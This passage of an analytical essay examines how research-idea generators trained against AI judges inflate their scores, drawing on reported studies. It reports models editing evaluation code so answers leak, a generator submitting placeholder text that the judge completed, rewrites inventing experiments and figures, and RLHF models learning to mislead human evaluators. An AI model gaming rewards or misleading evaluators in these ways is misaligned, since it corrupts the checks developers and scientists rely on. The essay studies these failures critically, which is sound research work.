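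Expert reviewers had already scored the ideas as written. A second group of 58 reviewers then scored the finished projects. Neither group knew who or what had come up with the ideas. All scores are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
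| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before execution, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After execution, they scored slightly lower on every measure, although these differences could be due to chance when the analysis uses one average score per idea. The drop in the AI ideas' scores is much more certain. It was significantly larger than the drop for human ideas on all four measures. On effectiveness, the AI ideas lost nearly two points, while the human ideas lost almost nothing.

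Poor execution doesn't seem to explain this. Reviewers rated both sets of projects as about equally faithful to the original idea and found the code equally good. The researchers spent less time on the AI ideas, 94 hours on average compared with 113, but they were slightly more familiar with the topics of those ideas.

This is partly because the first reviewers had to imagine the results. Some wrote that an idea would be exciting if the experiments succeeded, and seem to have scored it on that assumption. The second reviewers could see whether the experiments had succeeded. They also noticed missing baselines, high computing costs and weak experimental designs, which the first group had mostly overlooked.

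Some AI ideas were also hard to carry out as proposed. One included a plan for native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which was a major reason for its high excitement scores. The researcher who carried it out replaced the human raters with a language model to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticized the lack of human evaluation. Five other AI ideas lost their human evaluations in the same way, but none of the human ideas did. Another AI idea relied on a dataset that didn't exist. A proposal can get credit for an expensive study without anyone having to pay for it, even if it uses no promotional adjectives. But leaving out the six ideas that lost their human evaluations didn't shrink the gap.

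The scores before and after execution were almost unrelated. Among the AI ideas, the correlations were 0.17 for effectiveness, −0.09 for the overall score and −0.32 for excitement. Among the human ideas, they were 0.02, 0.16 and 0.21. With so few ideas, none of these is distinguishable from zero. Averages of a few reviews are also noisy, which pulls the correlations towards zero, so the underlying relationship may be stronger. But if the pattern holds up, an expert-preference model that perfectly predicted the first reviewers' scores would be of very little use for predicting which of these ideas would work.

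The study covered only one narrow kind of research and a model from 2024. Nobody had trained that model against a judge of research ideas, so the gap between how good its ideas looked and how well they turned out appeared without overoptimization. Training against reviewers like the first group could widen that gap.

The study also cost about $120,000 before computing costs, at $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus for each researcher and $50 for each of 181 reviews. Testing all 32,000 ideas from Tong and colleagues' training run the same way would take more than 1,600 working years and about $90 million.

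### Training on experimental results

Some experiments can run without people. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system that takes an idea in plain language, has a language model turn it into code, runs the code, and returns the measured result. They used it on two problems, improving the training of a small model for mathematics, measured by its accuracy, and training a small language model faster, measured by how well it predicted text after 25 minutes of training.

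Hype, such as calling an idea revolutionary, has no effect on this reward unless it somehow changes the code. Promising a study that nobody runs also earns no credit.

Si and colleagues then used the results as rewards to train a generator with 30 billion parameters. The average idea improved, and on the mathematics problem average accuracy rose from 25% to 34% over 40 rounds of training, counting ideas that failed to run as zero. The unmodified method scored 48%, so the average idea still lowered accuracy. The best idea in each round, which matters more for science, did not clearly improve.

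In this case, testing removed the generator's incentive to oversell, but the generator learned to propose safe, dull ideas. On the second problem, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas in the first round and 119 of 128 near the end. One replaced a standard component of the model with another, and the other averaged several saved versions of the model. The generator's reasoning before each idea also became much shorter. Ideas that followed long reasoning more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated, and a failed run received no reward.

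Searching for ideas without further training the models worked better. Si and colleagues showed existing models how earlier ideas had performed and asked for new ones, for up to ten rounds. The best idea for the mathematics problem reached 69.4%, compared with 68.8% for the best student in a Stanford course that had set the same problem. On the second problem, the best idea cut the time to reach a target from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, while the human record was 2.1 minutes.

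Cheating is still possible in an experiment. While Si and colleagues were developing the system, models several times changed the code so that the trained model could see the words it was supposed to predict. The team then locked the code that measures performance. Some of the winning idea's lead on the mathematics problem could also be luck, because it was the best of hundreds scored on the same validation questions. Si and colleagues did not test whether the winning ideas would help larger models or work on other datasets, so a paper that presented 69.4% as a general advance in training would be hype, even though the experiment was real.

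Each idea for the second problem used eight graphics processors for 25 minutes, so a round of 128 ideas occupied 1,024 processors at once. Over 68 rounds, testing some 8,700 ideas took about 29,000 processor-hours. This costs far less than human labour, but the method depends on having experiments that take minutes and a single number that defines success. A five-year clinical trial has neither, and a new theory in sociology may never have such a number.

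### Predicting the result instead

An option that takes fewer resources is to train a judge to predict which ideas will work. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards that ranked machine-learning methods by performance. A language model described each method from its paper, leaving out the results. The judge's task was to predict which of two methods had scored higher on a given test.

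An 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.1% accuracy after training, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5. As with Scientific Judge, a choice counted only if it was correct in both orders, so chance was 25%. Rewording the better idea barely affected the trained models, which suggests they weren't relying on particular phrases.

This judge learned from measured performance, so it should be less likely than a citation-trained judge to reward a fashionable topic or a sweeping claim. But the measurements mostly come from the methods' own papers, so cherry-picked results enter the data as fact. The data also contain only methods that somebody built and published. Most of a generator's ideas won't get that far, and the judge's training data include few ideas that sounded sensible but failed.

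The judge did less well on machine-learning problems that didn't involve language, such as predicting the properties of molecules. The same model scored 45.7% on these, and the best version scored 49.1%. These figures are hard to interpret, because a model that picked one idea at random and kept its choice when the order was reversed would score 50%. On a set of ideas that another team had collected, the best version reached 67.5%.

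Mule and colleagues also saw signs of weaknesses that a generator could exploit. Most of their trained models favored newer ideas on the easiest pairs. One version began to justify its choices by calling an idea "more recent", although the descriptions contained no dates. A generator trained against it might learn to make its ideas sound up to date. Mule and colleagues propose using such models to provide rewards, but they haven't tested one with a generator. During training, such a model would be another frozen judge, with different mistakes from the others.

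### Testing only some of the ideas

A developer could combine a judge that takes little compute with occasional real tests. In principle, rare tests can deter exaggeration if the penalty is large enough. Science can't make the penalty for hype very large, but a developer can set it to any value.

Training methods like Tong and colleagues' make this harder because they scale rewards by the spread within each group. The winner in a group of eight scores about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If a test exposes the winner as exaggerated, even an enormous penalty can't push it more than about 2.6 standard deviations below the average, because the penalty also increases the spread. For exaggeration to bring no advantage on average, the developer would have to test more than a third of the winners, using tests that catch every exaggeration.

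With 4,000 groups, that means testing about 1,460 ideas, which would take human researchers more than 70 working years at 100 hours each. If the experiments were as short as those on Si and colleagues' second problem, the tests would take about 5,000 processor-hours, which many developers can afford. A version of the training method that Mule and colleagues tried leaves out this scaling, so the penalty could be larger and the tests less frequent, but a few huge penalties would make training erratic.

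Penalizing every failure would also discourage ambitious ideas, as the safe ideas in Si and colleagues' experiment suggest. A better penalty would target the gap between what an idea claims and what it delivers. The generator could state a probability $p$ that its idea will beat the existing method. After the test, the developer would subtract

$$(p - o)^2,$$

where $o$ is 1 if the idea succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average this penalty is smallest when $p$ is the true probability of success. A long shot that the generator presented as a long shot would then lose very little by failing, while a long shot that it presented as a sure thing would lose a lot. Scientists face nothing this precise when they write a grant application.

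### Can a developer's reputation stand in for the model's?

A generator has no career to lose, but its developer might have a reputation to lose. In one respect, that reputation should be easier to check than a scientist's, because more test results would be available. If 1,000 laboratories each receive an idea from the same generator and 5% of them try it, there will be 50 results, enough to distinguish a generator whose ideas usually work from one whose ideas usually don't. A scientist with 40 papers, tested at the same rate, would have two results.

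But the results have to become public, and a laboratory that wastes a month on a bad idea has little reason to announce it. It may not even blame the generator, since most research ideas fail. The same three links therefore apply to developers, and the second looks at least as weak as in psychology.

Concern for reputation can also encourage inflation. A developer who publishes a new generator needs evidence that it is good, and the easiest evidence to get is a high score from human or AI judges of the written ideas, like the win rates that Tong and colleagues reported. If inflation raises these scores, it also improves the developer's reputation, at least until someone runs the experiments.

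Developers who carry out their generator's proposals themselves have more reason to care whether the proposals work. They spend their own computing budget, so they lose money on each proposal that was only well written, and they find out without waiting for a replication. They can then change the reward. A company that only sells the proposals passes most of that loss on to its customers.

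## What do AI judges reward when only the presentation changes?

Funding records can't separate the effect of bold writing from that of better ideas, but AI judges make it easy to test the effect of writing. A researcher can rewrite a paper, try to keep its methods and results the same, and compare the judge's scores for the two versions. Two teams did this in 2026 with submissions to ICLR, the machine-learning conference.

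### Six ways to rewrite a paper

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, took 120 submissions to ICLR 2026, 20 from each of six bands of human ratings. Two language models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, rewrote each paper along six dimensions, one at a time and in both directions. For example, one version might claim novelty more assertively and its counterpart more cautiously. Five AI reviewers scored the originals and all 2,880 rewrites on a ten-point scale, without being told which version they had.

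The table gives the average change from the original score across both rewriters, all five reviewers and two sets of reviewing instructions.

| What the rewrite changed | Positive version | Change | Negative version | Change | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence framing | stresses the reported comparisons | +0.29 | plays them down | −0.30 | 0.59 |
| Novelty stance | more assertive | +0.19 | more cautious | −0.35 | 0.54 |
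| Scope | broader | +0.14 | narrower | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Contributions | listed prominently | +0.19 | worked into the text | +0.05 | 0.14 |
| Technical register | more formal | +0.14 | plainer | +0.03 | 0.11 |
| Vocabulary and syntax | more complex | +0.02 | simpler | +0.01 | 0.01 |

Presentation changed scores much more than average for some combinations of rewriter, reviewer and instructions. Stressing the evidence raised scores by as much as 0.93 points, and cautious novelty claims lowered them by as much as 0.73. These shifts are large enough to affect decisions. Versions that stressed their evidence reached a score of 6, a weak accept, 13 percentage points more often than versions that played it down.

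The AI reviewers also scored soundness, presentation and contribution separately. Evidence framing and novelty stance affected the contribution and soundness scores more than the presentation score, which suggests the reviewers were treating a change in wording as a change in scientific merit rather than simply finding some versions better written.

Complex vocabulary and syntax made almost no difference, so these five general-purpose models don't seem to reward complex prose, though a judge trained on older papers might.

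### Do weak papers gain the most?

Rewriting tended to raise the scores of papers that an AI reviewer had originally scored low and reduce the scores of papers it had scored high. When the rewriters made all six positive changes at once, papers that originally scored 1 to 3 gained 1.42 points on average, while those that scored 8 or more lost 0.88.

Much of the apparent benefit of rewriting bad papers is probably regression to the mean. Each AI reviewer normally read each version once, and a single score is partly chance. A paper that scored low by chance will tend to score higher on a second reading even if its text is unchanged. The limits of the scale add to the effect, because a paper with a very low score has little room to fall.

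Two results support this explanation. First, when Li and colleagues grouped the same papers by their human ratings instead, the pattern nearly vanished, with average gains between 0.10 and 0.28 points in every group. Second, low-scoring papers gained whether their novelty claims became bolder or more cautious. The 12 papers that GPT-5.5 had scored 3 as a reviewer under the standard instructions gained 0.58 points when it rewrote them with bolder claims and 0.50 when it made the claims more cautious.

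The gap between the positive and negative versions is therefore better evidence than either version's change from the original, because both changes are measured from the same original score and any luck in that score cancels out. For evidence framing, novelty and scope, the positive version scored higher than the negative one in more than 100 of the 120 papers.

### A new version for 25 cents

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) gave the rewriter much more freedom in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, the position paper that Hullman was answering. They had an AI reviewer assess 60 ICLR 2026 papers. They then gave a second language model each paper's full text, AI review and score, and asked for a version that would earn a 10. They call this "paper laundering", and each rewrite cost about $0.25.

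The experiment tested all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriters and three reviewers. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, and every reviewer raised more papers' scores than it lowered. GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did. Both rewriters were GPT models, so the GPT reviewers may have been favoring text that resembled their own.

Producing the text costs 25 cents a paper, which under the economic model of hype is too little to restrain the author. Any remaining restraint has to come from conscience or fear of getting caught.

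On balance, the rewriter added both hedging and emphasis. Per paper, it added about 52 hedging words, such as "may" and "suggests", and removed about 29. It also added about 34 words of emphasis, such as "strong" and "robust", and removed 23. Baumann and colleagues report increases of 78% and 45%, but these percentages compare the words added with the words removed, not the finished papers with the originals.

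The team also read five of the papers that had gained at least a point. Most of the changes were stylistic, but one paper now included an invented experiment with made-up accuracy figures, another a theorem without a proof, and a third a section answering questions from imaginary reviewers. The prompts had asked the rewriter to address every weakness and add missing content, but a language model can't honestly supply a missing experiment. So the average gain of 0.45 points doesn't cleanly measure the effect of style alone.

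### How closely does this resemble human hype?

Assertive novelty claims and broad scope are classic hype, and the AI reviewers preferred both. But in Li and colleagues' data, cautious framing hurt papers more than bold framing helped them. The economic model predicts roughly this when reviewers expect some exaggeration from everyone. A simpler explanation is that many authors may already have claimed about as much as their evidence supported, and the instructions allowed no more than that.

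Evidence framing is less like human hype. A rewrite that makes a real comparison more prominent may not exaggerate anything, and a conscientious scientist might make the same edit. But if the rewrite raises the soundness score, that is still inflation, and a filter for promotional language wouldn't catch it.

The extra hedging makes the rewrites less like human hype, since NIH applicants hedged less over time. Baumann and colleagues' rewriter added both caution and emphasis, perhaps because it was responding to an AI review, and such reviews often criticize overclaiming. The word counts can't show which edits raised the scores. A model could learn to qualify the details while keeping the main claim bold, and a reader might mistake the result for careful science.

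### Why training could go much further

Rewriting a paper several times produced diminishing returns. When Claude Opus 4.8 made all six positive changes at once, scores under the standard instructions rose by 0.29 points after one round, 0.41 after two and 0.44 after three. GPT-5.5's rewrites gained only 0.08 points after three rounds. Li and colleagues also showed the rewriter a review of its first attempt, but on average this worked no better than asking for a second rewrite without a review.

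The judges may still have had many weaknesses left to exploit. The rewriter applied the same instructions each time and never saw how its last version had scored, so it may just have run out of changes that it considered improvements. Nobody generated 50 versions and kept the best, either, while reinforcement learning does something closer to that thousands of times. A prompting experiment can reveal a judge's weakness, but it probably underestimates how much training could gain from exploiting it.

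The experiment could also overstate the effect of presentation if the rewriting changed the content. Li and colleagues instructed the rewriters to preserve methods, values and findings, and a program checked that citations, code and most equations had survived, but it didn't check whether the sentences still meant the same thing. If a rewriter accidentally corrected a mistake or strengthened a finding, the experiment would count the resulting gain as an effect of presentation.

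### Lenient judges and stern instructions

AI reviewers also tend to give generous scores. Under the standard instructions, all five AI reviewers in Li and colleagues' study rated the original papers higher than human reviewers had, by between 0.4 and 2.9 points on average. The most generous, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, gave 104 of the 120 papers an 8, so its scores can't distinguish those 104 papers from one another.

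Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, tested nine open-weight models and found they overrated papers by 3 to 5 points. The models were off by 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers that humans had rated 3 or lower, but by only about 0.6 to 1.0 on papers rated 7 or higher. A model that gave every paper an 8 without reading it would produce much the same pattern, so the smaller errors on highly rated papers are weak evidence that the models can judge strong papers.

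Research generators often produce proposals rather than finished papers, so leniency toward weak proposals is the more direct concern. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,099 ICLR submissions into proposals by extracting the hypothesis and planned experiments and leaving out the results. It labeled each proposal sound or unsound from the original reviewers' soundness scores, and dropped papers with middling scores. Twelve language models then judged whether the planned experiments could properly test the hypothesis.

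On average, the models approved 74.0% of the unsound proposals. The original reviewers had seen the results, which might have made some plans look worse in hindsight, so 12 machine-learning researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. But only one researcher judged each proposal, so the study doesn't measure how often experts would disagree.

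The models did respond to content. When Ho and colleagues took 100 sound proposals and inserted experiments that plainly didn't fit the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model was much worse at catching the subtler flaws that real proposals have. Training a generator against such a judge would push it to avoid obvious nonsense, but would do much less to make it fix a weak baseline.

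As a remedy, Ho and colleagues tried telling the judge to call a proposal unsound unless it was clearly strong.

| Average over 12 models | Standard instructions | Stern instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| Difference | 17.8 points | 16.3 points |

With the stern instructions, the judges approved far fewer proposals of both kinds, but on average they were no better at telling them apart. The instructions did help Claude Opus 4.6, raising the difference from 25 to 39 points. But GPT-5.4, which had been the best of the 12 under the standard instructions with a difference of 39 points, rejected every proposal under the stern ones.

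In their strict instructions, Li and colleagues told the reviewer to require concrete evidence for high ratings and not to reward presentation unless it changed the scientific assessment. Scores fell by 1.36 points on average, but the ranking of the papers stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.86 between the two sets of instructions. The effect of the rewrites didn't shrink consistently, and for evidence framing, the gap between the positive and negative versions grew from 0.46 to 0.72 points. A reviewer looking for concrete evidence may respond more to a paper that displays its evidence prominently. The lower scores also left more room to rise, especially with Gemini.

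Telling a judge to be stricter therefore works much like the flat discount described earlier, which hardly changes what a generator learns. A fixed judge with a harsher prompt hasn't learned anything new about which claims to distrust, unlike an experienced reviewer or a retrained judge.

Stricter instructions can make presentation matter more. Under the standard instructions, 74% of the original papers scored at least 6, and three rounds of rewriting by Claude Opus 4.8 raised this to 81%. Under the strict instructions, the share rose from 32% to 48%. More papers started below the threshold, so rewriting could move more of them above it.

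### One judge or many reviewers?

Baumann and colleagues argue that AI judges make a more dangerous kind of error than human reviewers do. Different people overlook different things, so some of their errors cancel out when an editor combines several reviews. AI models learn from similar data and may overlook the same things, so a trick that fools one could fool them all.

The statistics of averaging make this precise. Suppose each reviewer's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ reviews then has an error variance of

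$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If reviewers' errors are independent, averaging four scores cuts the error variance to a quarter of a single reviewer's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four scores cuts it only to 62.5%, and averaging a thousand would still leave it above half.

In Baumann and colleagues' sample of 60 papers, scores from GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.49, while AI and human scores had a correlation of only 0.15. The low correlation with human scores is, on its own, little evidence against the AI reviewers, because scores from two human reviewers of the same paper were about as weakly correlated (0.14 in the sample and 0.18 across all ICLR 2026 papers). GPT-5.1 agreed with individual human reviewers (0.26) more than they agreed with one another.

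The three correlations are more informative together. Suppose each score is the group's shared view plus individual noise. If the AI models and the humans had the same shared view, their scores would have a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.49 \times 0.14} \approx 0.26$. The actual correlation is 0.15, which is 57% of that. So the AI models' shared view seems to overlap with the humans', but a good part of it is their own. This is a rough estimate because it uses only 60 papers and two AI models.

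The AI models' shared view could reflect an insight that people lack. Akella and colleagues found that AI scores tracked later citations more closely than they tracked human scores. But citations are also biased, so this finding doesn't settle whether the models share an insight or a bias.

The evidence on whether tricks carry over from one AI judge to another is mixed. All five of Li and colleagues' AI reviewers generally preferred the positive versions on evidence, novelty and scope, but they disagreed about whether a rewrite improved on the original. When GPT-5.5 made all six positive changes, GPT-5 mini raised its scores by 0.12 points on average, while Claude Sonnet 5 lowered its scores by 0.14. The reviewers also hardly agreed on which papers gained most, with correlations close to zero. This counts against a trick that works on every judge, but less than it seems to, because if a trick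 helped every paper by about the same amount, the differences in gain between papers would be mostly noise and the correlations would still be close to zero.

The usual reply to Baumann and colleagues is that human review is hardly a high standard, and they concede much of this. They cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference in which about half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision from different reviewers. Human reviewers also have well-documented biases, and some authors and reviewers have colluded to get papers accepted.

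Averaging human ratings also cancels only the errors that people don't share. Hype could hardly have become standard in whole fields if what worked on one reviewer never worked on another. In Boutron and colleagues' trial, averaging the ratings of more clinicians would have measured the effect of spin more precisely without removing it. That effect, about 0.7 points, is slightly larger than the 0.59-point gap for evidence framing among the AI reviewers, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Neither of the teams that tested AI reviewers gave its rewritten papers to human reviewers, so we don't know whether people would have resisted the same changes better.

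Scientists rarely know who will review their work, so writing for one referee's peculiar tastes is a poor strategy, and they mostly learn what reviewers in general like. A generator trained against a single frozen judge is scored by the same judge at every step, so it can learn that judge's peculiar preferences as well. A developer could reduce this problem by averaging several AI judges. With Li and colleagues' five reviewers, averaging would dilute Claude Sonnet 5's general bias against rewritten papers, but it would leave the preference for prominently displayed evidence, because the reviewers share it.

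## What have research generators done when trained against a judge?

A generator in training gets a score for every attempt and adjusts to it, whereas an author rewriting a paper for an AI reviewer has to guess which changes helped. The generator can therefore find weaknesses in the judge that no author would think to look for. In *Debate as Reward*, the generator learned to get nearly perfect scores without proposing any ideas. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model whose research plans experts preferred but found harder to carry out. Tong and colleagues report no failure for their generator, Scientific Thinker, but only language models examined its ideas.

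### A generator that got the judge to do its work

The judge in *Debate as Reward* compared the generator's proposals with published papers. The team took papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences and had a language model turn each one into a research question that didn't reveal the paper's method. The generator proposed a method for answering the question, and the judge gave a reward of 1 if the core method matched the one in the paper's abstract and 0 if it didn't. The team chose this design because language models are better at recognizing similarity than novelty. It should also leave little room for hype, since calling an idea revolutionary doesn't make it more similar to the published one.

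The generator still found ways to exploit the judge. Some ideas became far too long, some stayed vague, and others went into great detail about something irrelevant. In the strangest failure, the average reward stayed close to zero for the first six passes through the training data, then rose sharply and was close to 1 by the eleventh.

The generator had stopped proposing ideas and was submitting placeholder text such as "... your answer here ...", but judging by the reward alone, it seemed to have made a breakthrough. The judge was a language model that could see the real abstract, so it filled in the blank as it reasoned. It then compared its own idea with the abstract, found a good match, and gave the generator full marks. The team discovered this by reading outputs that had earned a reward of 1.

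The generator may have found the trick by accident. Its instructions included a template with a bracketed phrase where the idea should go, and a model that copied the template without filling it in would produce something similar. Low rewards early in training would have helped the trick spread. When all eight answers to a question score 0, the generator learns nothing from them, but if seven honest attempts score 0 and one placeholder scores 1, all the positive reinforcement goes to the placeholder.

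The team tried more than 50 ways of prompting the judge and settled on a debate between copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Two copies compare the idea with the abstract and challenge each other's reasoning, and a third decides. The team now instructs the two debaters not to supply an idea themselves if they receive only a placeholder. The team compared judges on 177 cases labelled by seven experts, including some outputs from runs in which the generator had exploited the judge.

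| | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded ideas that really matched (precision) | 85% | 100% |
| Matching ideas that earned a reward (recall) | 49% | 30% |
| Correct verdicts overall | 82% | 78% |

The debate made slightly more mistakes overall, because it rejected 70% of the ideas that deserved a reward. The team accepted this, reasoning that a missed reward does less harm than a false one, which can teach the generator to fool the judge. That seems right, at least as long as some honest ideas still earn a reward.

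But the perfect precision is less certain than it looks. Judging from the percentages, about 56 of the 177 cases were real matches, and the debate rewarded only about 17 of them. Even if all 17 rewards were correct, the true share of false rewards could be as high as 16% at the 95% confidence level, which is no better than the single judge's 15%. Repeating the test five times gave the same result, but every run used the same cases. The team had also used those cases to choose between designs, which favors the one they chose.

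A generator also gets far more than 177 attempts. The full training set has 2,476 questions, so eight ideas per question over 15 passes would produce about 297,000 ideas. A single exploit missing from the expert-labelled cases could be enough to repeat the episode.

Human experts rated ideas from the final trained generator and the untrained model on 30 open research questions from PhD candidates, without knowing which system had written which idea. On a five-point scale, the trained generator averaged 3.43 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the untrained model, and 3.38 for effectiveness, compared with 2.93. The improvement is encouraging because these questions had no answer key. However, the trained generator wrote ten ideas per question and picked one for novelty, while the untrained model apparently wrote only one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the selection.

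The trained generator scored 3.13 on feasibility, below the untrained model's 3.29. The paper therefore overstates the result when it describes the trained generator's ideas as "more novel and feasible".

### Plans that became more thorough and less practical

Goel and colleagues used a less rigid answer key. They had a language model extract from each published paper a research goal and ten requirements that a good plan should meet. For a goal about improving the instructions that language models use to operate software tools, one requirement was that the method should work with different language models. The generator saw the goal and wrote a plan.

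The judge was a frozen copy of the 30-billion-parameter generator from before training. It could grade plans usefully because it saw the requirements and a reference solution, which the generator didn't. The reward was the share of requirements that the plan met without violating any of seven general guidelines, such as being specific, justifying its choices and not wasting effort.

In early experiments, the plans grew much longer. A longer plan is more likely to touch on each requirement, and language models tend to rate longer answers higher. Goel and colleagues therefore capped plans at 750 words and subtracted one point, the maximum score, from any plan that exceeded the limit. The limit did not apply to the generator's reasoning before it wrote the plan.

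The cap didn't prevent overoptimization. The team had a stronger model, Claude 4 Sonnet, grade plans from different stages of training. Both graders' scores rose at first, but from about step 120 only the frozen judge's kept rising. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary instructions. The later plans contained more unnecessary details, which Goel and colleagues think may have fooled the weaker judge. They used the version from step 100 for their main results.

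On one guideline, which covers how economical a plan is with money and effort, the frozen judge's scores rose during training while Claude's fell.

In an unusually thorough human check, 25 machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing the trained generator's plans for 100 research goals with the untrained model's. Three experts compared the plans for each goal.

| Which plan is better? | Share preferring the trained generator's plan |
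|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Investigates the question soundly | 72.5% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Makes clear what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasible, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

This is good evidence that training against an imperfect judge can improve research plans by human standards. When all three experts agreed, they chose the trained generator's plan for 31 goals and the untrained model's for two. The improvement was consistent but fairly small, with the average score rising from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10.

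The trained generator lost on the two questions that matter most to the person carrying out the plan. An extra control experiment can take perhaps a month to run, even though proposing it takes only a sentence. Experts expected the more thorough plans to produce better results, but nobody carried them out, and in Si and colleagues' study, reviewers' scores for ideas were almost unrelated to how the finished projects turned out.

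The experts also saw only plans from step 100, before the two graders diverged, so we don't know whether or when they would have noticed the decline that Claude's scores suggested. Goel and colleagues compared the majority verdicts of three leading models, including Claude, with those of the experts and found only modest agreement, 0.297 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. By the experts' standards, the best version could therefore have come before or after step 100.

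### A test with the same question as the training

The larger version of Scientific Thinker won 81.5% of comparisons against the same model without the training. Three language models decided the comparisons, using the same prompt as the training judge, which was to pick which of two papers has more citations. The test can show that the generator's success carries over to other judges given the same question, but not that its ideas are good.

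Tong and colleagues defend the test by pointing out that a majority vote of the three models picks the more-cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But those papers reported completed research, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the vote judges abstracts with no research behind them.

A control experiment makes the result harder to interpret. When the team trained the same generator against a version of the judge that had not yet learned from citations, the generator still beat its untrained version 73.0% of the time. So 23 of the 31.5 percentage points above an even split appeared without any citation data. Most of what the generator learned may be how to write abstracts that language models in general rate highly. Those ratings could reflect good judgment or a weakness that the models share.

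The team also compared Scientific Thinker with GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, three leading models at the time, and used the same three models as judges. The generator won 30.3% of these comparisons on average before training and 54.2% afterwards. The trained generator beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 more often than not, but won only 43.0% of its comparisons with Gemini 3 Pro. One short training run may have made a 30-billion-parameter model better than two of the three at coming up with research ideas, but inflation would produce the same result.

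Tong and colleagues print three pairs of ideas from before and after training. One pair responds to a paper that found a popular training method mostly amplifies abilities a model already has. The trained generator proposes a bonus for exploring unlikely solutions. Although no one had run the experiment, its abstract reports success in mathematics, coding and science, and calls the method a "paradigm shift". It also reports that the model's answers became less varied overall while its correct answers became more varied.

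However, the untrained model's abstract also reports successful experiments that never happened, so training didn't introduce the invented findings. The prompt asks for an abstract like one for a typical academic paper, and those usually report results. Three examples are too few to show whether training made the invented findings bolder or more frequent.

Gemini 3 Pro, one of the evaluators, called the trained generator's idea "better-branded". A good name may well attract citations, but it doesn't make an experiment more likely to work. Scientific Judge correctly predicted that Google's report on Gemini 2.5 would have more citations than a paper about extracting information from text, and one reason it gave was Google's "institutional and brand influence". A generator trained to win such comparisons could learn to name its ideas like products.

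### Which of these failures look like hype?

Human researchers also add superfluous detail, invent results and coin catchy names. Most referees have probably seen a grant proposal with an extra experiment for every possible objection. Such a proposal can make the research look better than it is, even if it contains no promotional words.

The placeholder has no such counterpart, because any human reviewer would reject it at once. The same goes for the stories in Baldo and colleagues' experiment, almost all of which contained the word "galactic". These failures come from the quirks of one judge, and the history of scientific hype would not have helped anyone predict them.

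The obvious failures are probably less dangerous in the long run, because developers can find them by reading a few outputs. But a plan with too many experiments looks fine to a casual reader, and Goel and colleagues needed another grader to notice the problem. If developers keep fixing the failures they can see, the remaining ones will fool human readers as well as the judge, and so will look more like ordinary hype.

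### Can training teach a model to mislead people?

In 2024, Wen and colleagues published *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward reflects human preferences, to train models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs. After training, the models were better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers. Wen and colleagues presented this as a side effect of ordinary training, not the result of an experiment designed to produce deception.

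Other researchers who had planned to build on this work later found serious problems in the code for the story task. The judge received the question, the possible answers and the model's argument, but not the story. The model received only the first 482 tokens, or a few hundred words. The critics had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it rated 86% to 89% of them as lacking enough information to answer the question. A model that can't find the right answer can still learn to argue well for a wrong one. In the critics' rerun, the trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

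The critics then gave the judge and the model the whole story, switched to a newer model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose above 70% as the judge's score went up, so the model was learning to answer correctly. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model didn't learn to exploit the judge. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original result. The critics reran only one version of the story task and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

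Wen and colleagues replied that they had left the information out deliberately, because human evaluators often have to judge work without seeing everything. They pointed out that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the full stories either. The critics answered that those judges had other help, such as a tool for verifying quotations, and that the paper never mentions the choice to leave information out.

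The critics have the better argument about training chatbots, because a developer who wants correct answers about a text would normally make sure that both the model and the judge can read it. But the disputed setup is much closer to normal for research ideas, where the answer depends on an experiment nobody has run and neither the generator nor the judge can look it up. A good judge does know something about which kinds of ideas tend to work, so it is better informed than a judge without the story. Still, if missing information encourages models to sound right instead of being right, research ideas should be a particularly difficult case.

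### Restraints that developers can add

Two of the three runs did not use the KL penalty, a standard restraint, and relied on other restraints instead. *Debate as Reward* set the penalty to zero. Goel and colleagues dropped it after testing a smaller generator, which met 29.7% of requirements without the penalty and 23.3% with it, as graded by Claude.

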